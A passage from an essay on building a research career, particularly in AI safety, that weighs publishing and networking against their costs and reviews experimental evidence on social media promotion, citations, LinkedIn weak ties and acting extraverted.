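One reader of Hall's essay asked who would attend the events if everyone hosted them. Another replied that this would be a great problem to have, since most scenes don't have enough hosts. That is probably true of events but less true of jobs, and a third commenter in the thread on frontpage complained that networking has far more sellers than buyers.

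The EA Forum commenter from the previous section has the best reply, which is that proof of skill can fill a post that would otherwise have stayed empty. How often this happens depends on why the post is empty. If a nonprofit can't find anyone it trusts to lead a team, a researcher who has visibly led one can fill that post. But if its only supervisor has time for one junior, it will hire only one, however many applicants have good portfolios.

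Even with a fixed number of jobs, public projects can benefit the work by helping employers choose better researchers. In the earlier made-up example, they raised the chance that a chosen applicant was excellent from 20% to 71%. The applicants as a group gain nothing, but an effective altruist should be pleased with the better choice even if someone else got the job. By the same reasoning, telling people about one's work is harmful if it makes employers choose worse. Brennan writes in *You can't join the secret inner circle of cool effective altruists* that a person who gets a job over a better candidate by knowing the right people does more harm than if they had done nothing.

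Telling people about your work can also be useful in itself. A post that explains a common bug helps people who have it no matter how many others are posting that week, while a post that only advertises its author's talent has to compete with the rest for attention.

### The wrong readers and too many yeses

A writer with a large audience may lose the good opinion of some people in it. Beverly Hart worked for Democrats in the US House of Representatives for five years and posted no videos about it until she had decided to leave. She says in Roll Call's *Influencer or Hill staffer* (2025) that posting could have affected her job, and that she already struggled to be taken seriously as a 28-year-old woman and legislative director. Each congressional office sets its own rules, so a junior employee should ask before posting.

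Hart's videos were jokes about office life, such as guessing people's political party from their backpacks, so her case shows little about the risk of serious policy writing. ChinaTalk's guide calls writing online "the most surefire way to get your first job in policy". Many applicants have good grades, but a body of published analysis shows an employer how someone thinks. The guide tells students to heavily discount the fear that someone will dig up an old post and ruin their career, as long as they can avoid personal attacks. It was written by someone who built a career on a newsletter, and it warns that nearly everyone who gives career advice will recommend the path they took themselves.

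ChinaTalk and Hart can both be right, since students have no boss whom their posts could embarrass. It usually makes sense to publish policy opinions before taking a job with a politician. After that, the 80,000 Hours adviser's warning about posting online applies.

Technical researchers' posts may reach only people who already agree with them. LessWrong is excellent for getting quick, detailed comments, but some academics distrust it. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote that some claims on the site lead established researchers to conclude that its users are confident but know very little. When he asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues, a common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Transformer reports that researchers who study language processing are frustrated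 that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability often reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream venues.

The forums are faster than conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is like three years elsewhere. But a researcher can post a result on a forum now and submit the paper later. They will probably need the paper to persuade academics, but may never need it to get a job at a safety nonprofit.

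Some people can't publish freely. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Staff at such a company may have to rely on their colleagues to recognize their ability.

Saying yes too often can also be a mistake, even when each commitment is reasonable on its own. Someone who accepts two 20-hour projects a month will spend 480 hours a year on them, or 12 working weeks. Each project might pass Nanda's test of a low downside, but together they could take up the time needed for a large project worth more than all of them. In the thread on frontpage, a commenter who otherwise likes the idea of creating luck warns that people can spend a lot of effort collecting "microlucks", get nowhere and burn out.

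Nanda has this problem himself. He takes on eight MATS participants about every six months, puts them in pairs and meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, which fits into one evening. But he told 80,000 Hours that he isn't very good at getting people to move on, so he had about 16 people, who would take about 12 hours a week at the same rate. A simple precaution is to treat time as part of the downside and set a limit in advance. Four hours a week is enough for about ten 20-hour projects a year, and any others can wait until the next year.

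## What the evidence says about visibility, contacts and hiring

### Does being seen help?

Well-known researchers may get more job offers because people have heard of them, or because they do better work. Separating these explanations requires publicising the work of some researchers, chosen at random, and not that of others. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Social media promotion improves job market outcomes*, did this with economists looking for jobs, most of them for the first time. Each candidate has a "job market paper", the piece of research they show to employers.

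In late 2022 the researchers contacted 2,714 candidates, 519 of whom put their paper online and wrote a tweet about it. A new Twitter account posted all 519 tweets. For 247 randomly chosen tweets, the researchers also asked an established economist who worked on similar subjects to share the tweet with a short, usually neutral comment. Eighty economists took part, with a median of 13,450 followers, and they shared 88% of the tweets assigned to them. Women and minorities had a two in three chance of being chosen for this extra promotion, and everyone else had a one in three chance. The analysis corrects for this difference.

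The following May, the researchers asked the candidates how they had done. The 95% interval in the table is roughly the range of effects that fit the data.

| Outcome | Average without promotion | Extra with promotion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views of the tweet | 899 | 3,970 | 2,940 to 5,000 |
| Likes | 3.9 | 11.8 | 8.4 to 15.2 |
| Interviews | 16.6 | 1.2 | −1.0 to 3.45 |
| Campus visits | 5.4 | 1.1 | 0.06 to 2.04 |
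| Job offers | 3.0 | 0.4 | −0.05 to 0.87 |

Promotion raised views by 441% in the published version and 442% in the earlier working paper, *Social Media and Job Market Success* (2024). It also gave candidates about one more campus visit, the stage between an interview and an offer. In the same data, candidates with a paper published or close to publication had about one more visit than those without. The evidence for extra offers is weaker because the interval includes zero. Promotion may have come too late to affect interviews, because many employers had already sent their invitations.

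The result for visits isn't very secure either. A fifth of the candidates never answered the final survey, and when the researchers allowed for the possibility that different kinds of people had dropped out of the two groups, the range of estimates for the effect on visits included zero. Promotion also had no clear effect on salaries or job satisfaction. Whether or not anyone had promoted them, 92% of respondents had found a job by the time of the survey, so at best promotion gave people more jobs to choose from. It might do more in a field where many applicants end up without a job, but this trial can't show that.

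The trial also can't show that people should promote themselves, because every candidate's tweet was posted and the only difference was whether a senior economist shared it. In Roberts' equation, "telling" means telling people about your own work. A newcomer who wanted to copy the group that did better in this trial would ask a respected researcher to share their paper.

Which economist a candidate is matched with seems to matter more than the size of that economist's audience. Candidates whose economist had a below-average following got 3.6 more interviews than those whose economist had a large one, and candidates with a highly cited economist got 2.1 more visits than those with a less cited one. The researchers matched candidates with economists by subject, not at random, so these comparisons are less reliable than the main results. Still, they are evidence against a formula that counts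 every listener equally.

Peter Rousseau, secretary of the American Economic Association, suggests a possible reason for this in his commentary on the trial, *Improving the job market in economics* (2026). Recruiters have hundreds of applications and little time, so it helps them to know that a candidate's research is close to that of a professor they know. Rousseau also says that recruiters sometimes dislike excessive self-promotion, which is another reason for candidates to let someone else promote their work.

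### Do the promoted take jobs from everyone else?

When the working paper came out, critics called the experiment unethical because helping some candidates would hurt the rest. Qiu and colleagues, like the EA Forum commenter, argued that better information can fill positions that employers would otherwise leave empty. In the 2024 scheme that matches new American doctors to hospitals, 2,510 of 38,494 positions stayed empty even though applicants outnumbered them.

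This argument is reasonable, but the trial doesn't test it. If promoted candidates had each gained half a visit and the others had each lost half, the difference between the groups would have been one visit. It would have been the same if promoted candidates had each gained a whole visit and the others had lost nothing. To tell these apart, researchers could promote no candidates in some subfields and most candidates in others, then check whether unpromoted candidates did worse where promotion was common.

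Rousseau expects that promoting everyone would mainly help candidates from outside the top departments, because the top candidates can only accept one job each. So far, the trial offers little support for this, because candidates from the top 30 institutions gained a lot from promotion, about 4.3 more interviews and 2.1 more visits.

### Tweets and citations

Publicity has done less for citations. *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by 11 biologists with popular Twitter accounts. Over roughly a year, each biologist tweeted ten randomly chosen papers from one journal. For each one, a random number generator also picked four papers from the same journal and month that the biologist did not tweet. This gave 110 tweeted papers and 440 for comparison.

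On the day of the tweet, people downloaded the tweeted papers 3.9 times as often as the others. Three years later, the tweeted papers had 7% more citations in one database and 12% more in another, differences small enough to be due to chance. The average tweet got about 3,000 views and 18 clicks on the link to the paper.

In an even longer trial in neurosurgery, *Does social media promotion influence citation counts?*, Schmidt, Theiler and colleagues (2025) followed 177 articles for four and a half years after a journal had posted one tweet each for half of them. The tweeted articles averaged 12.8 citations and the others 16.5. That difference could also be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the tweets helped.

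Some earlier trials did find more citations, though Branch and colleagues point out that several involved much more than an ordinary tweet. One gave readers free access to the promoted articles for a day. Another ran a campaign with press releases, custom graphics, YouTube and Wikipedia.

In AI research, *Position* (2024) looked at papers shared by two popular Twitter accounts. Papers shared by one account had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for similar papers it hadn't shared. For the other account, the figures were 31 and 12. But the people running these accounts may be good at picking papers that would have done well anyway. Given the results of the randomised trials, this skill at picking papers probably explains much of the gap.

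A tweet could help someone get a campus visit but not help a paper get cited. This is probably because a recruiter with hundreds of applications can be swayed by a small reason to look at one again, while a scientist only cites papers that are useful for their own work. Audience size doesn't explain the difference, since the biologists' tweets had about 3,000 views and the promoted economists' had about 4,900. If the explanation about recruiters and scientists is right, visibility will help most when someone is choosing between many people they know little about.

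### What years of posting do

In *#Science*, a preliminary draft, Schwarz and Streyczek (2025) studied 17,000 economists to see how years on social media, rather than a single tweet, affect people. They couldn't assign people to use Twitter, so they relied on a nearly random difference between economists. Those whose fellow doctoral students happened to work in subfields where Twitter was more popular were more likely to join.

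By their estimate, Twitter users published one extra paper every 2.2 years and gained 0.44 more co-authors a year. They also received 8.7 more citations a year, although slightly fewer per paper. So, contrary to SKMurphy's objection, telling people about their work doesn't seem to have left these economists with less time to do it. The new co-authors were mostly on Twitter too, and they probably made it easier to finish papers.

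Economists who used Twitter also became more likely to write about Covid-19, cryptocurrencies and Donald Trump, and their research became more similar to that of other users. This is the best evidence here for Wentworth's worry that people drift towards work that gets noticed. It doesn't show that the new topics were worse, since a pandemic is a good reason for an economist to change topics.

Newcomers may benefit less than these averages suggest. Economists who finished their doctorates in 2000 or later published more but didn't gain citations, and men gained more than women. The method also assumes that a fellow student's subfield affects someone's later research only through Twitter, which is doubtful because a friend who studies financial markets might interest them in the subject in person.

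### Do more contacts help?

Sociologists have long argued that acquaintances, or "weak ties", are better for finding work than close friends, who mostly hear about the same jobs as you do. LinkedIn experiments in 2015 and 2019 tested this by randomly varying the connections that "People You May Know" suggested to more than 20 million users, so that some made more weak ties and others made more strong ones.

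The main results come from the 2015 experiments. Researchers counted a success when someone joined a company where their connection had already worked for at least a year. New connections led to the most moves when the two people had around ten connections in common, and to fewer when they were complete strangers or belonged to the same close circle. When the researchers instead measured tie strength by how often two people messaged each other, the weakest ties led to the most moves.

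Any one connection still had well under a 1% chance of leading to a job. If the chance were 3 in 1,000, someone who made 50 new connections would have about a 14% chance of getting at least one job this way, and someone who made 350 would have about a 65% chance. This supports the advocates' claim that the number of connections matters, although few people can have 350 worthwhile conversations.

A simple comparison of the same data, without using the random variation, gave the opposite answer and made strong ties look better, probably because close colleagues have similar skills and often end up at the same companies anyway. People looking back on their own careers can make the same mistake by crediting a close friend for a job they would have found anyway.

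In the 2019 experiments, the researchers counted job applications because it was too early to count job moves. In industries well suited to AI, machine learning and remote work, weak ties led to more applications than strong ties did. This is encouraging for a field like AI safety, although more applications don't necessarily mean more jobs.

Participants in the same AI safety fellowship may soon have far more than ten connections in common. If the LinkedIn results apply to them, they would do better to spend less time meeting people from their own group and more time meeting people at organisations where they know only a few staff. The results give less support for writing to strangers. But LinkedIn users only had to click a button, so the experiments are weak evidence about an email that contains a useful result, like the one to Maya about her lie detector.

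Old contacts can be useful too. *Career Effects of Online Social Network Access at Labor Market Entry* uses the fact that Facebook reached some American colleges before others. Business and economics students who had it early were more likely to get early promotions and, later, senior jobs, partly because former classmates helped each other more. Keeping in touch with people from a course takes much less courage than writing to strangers, but Roberts' equation makes it easy to overlook because it emphasizes reaching more people.

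*The role of professional networks and institutional prestige* (Rottenkolber, Ali and colleagues, 2026) traced the first career moves of 172,000 academic researchers between 1996 and 2020. Researchers were more likely to choose an institution where a co-author, or a co-author's co-author, worked. But nearly 60% of moves abroad were to institutions where the researcher had no such tie and which had no established link with the researcher's old institution.

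These figures are also correlations, and the LinkedIn experiments are a good reason to be careful with them. A coral laboratory will tend to hire coral researchers, many of whom have already written papers with its staff. Co-authors also know each other's work first-hand, so their recommendations depend at least as much on doing the work as on telling people about it.

### Who finds it hardest?

In the earlier example, one person needed twice as long as another to do the same amount of telling. None of the studies below measured this difference, but some researchers have measured how people feel when they push themselves to be more outgoing. In *Costs and benefits of acting extraverted*, Jacques-Hamilton, Sun and Smillie (2019) randomly assigned 147 people to act extraverted for a week or to follow different instructions. According to the British Psychological Society's 2018 report on the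 trial, the second group had to be "unassuming, sensitive, calm and modest".

On average, people who acted extraverted had more positive feelings and felt more like themselves. The more introverted participants benefited less, and they also reported more tiredness and negative emotion and felt less authentic. According to the British Psychological Society, introverts reported these drawbacks when they looked back on the week, but they had enjoyed acting extraverted in the moment. They may have remembered the experience as worse than it was. That would still matter for a career, because people decide whether to go to the next meetup based on what they remember of the last one.

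Other studies found more positive results. Margolis and Lyubomirsky (2020) asked people to spend one week acting extraverted and another acting introverted. UC Riverside's *Research suggests happiest introverts may be extraverts* (2019) reports that acting extraverted improved well-being among the 123 participants.

*Happy but tired*, a study that surveyed 48 people five times a day for 12 days, found that sociable behaviour went with a better mood at the time and more tiredness three hours later. One of the researchers told PsyPost that introverts got no more tired than extraverts, but a study of 48 people could easily have missed a moderate difference. The participants also chose when to be sociable, which is probably less tiring than having to be sociable all week. A researcher who needs a clear head for difficult work might try scheduling calls at the end of the day.

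These studies are about talking to people. There is better evidence on how men and women differ in promoting their work in writing. Qiu and colleagues cite research that found women 28% less likely than men to share their own papers on Twitter. WIA Report's *Women Scientists Are Less Likely to Promote Their Research Online* reports that the gap was widest among prolific women at top institutions. When women did promote their papers, they gained slightly less attention than men did.

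Promotion by someone else may avoid this problem. In the economics trial, promoted women received 0.9 more job offers than other women, who averaged three. Promotion had no clear effect on offers for everyone else. The obvious explanation is that women had more to gain because they had promoted themselves less. Rousseau suggests that some departments may instead have wanted to hire more women, and that the tweets helped them find candidates they would have missed.

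A result for one subgroup is also more likely to be a fluke than a result for the whole sample, and the researchers found no significant extra benefit for underrepresented groups as a whole. Settling the question would require a larger trial that directly compares the gains for women and men. The same trial could also test how much it matters who promotes a paper, by having some candidates promote their own and senior colleagues promote the others'.

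### How to test it in AI safety

None of these experiments was about AI safety. The economics trial is probably the closest, since employers in both fields choose among many applicants partly based on their research. But most of the economists applied for more than 100 jobs in one season, which made it much easier to detect a small effect on visits.

A fellowship could run a similar trial by choosing half of its finished projects at random, asking senior researchers elsewhere to share them, and counting job offers a year later. If 30% of participants would get offers without this promotion and 40% with it, the trial would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so several programmes would probably have to work together. They could use fewer people by also counting interviews, as the economists did, though an interview is less useful than a job.

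Individuals can test smaller questions themselves. Someone who plans to write to 60 researchers could toss a coin before each email to decide whether to open with a question or with a result of their own. If one version gets replies 40% of the time and the other 10%, 60 emails will probably be enough to show the difference. If the rates are 15% and 10%, the test would need well over a thousand emails, and the sender would do better to skip it and use the version they prefer.
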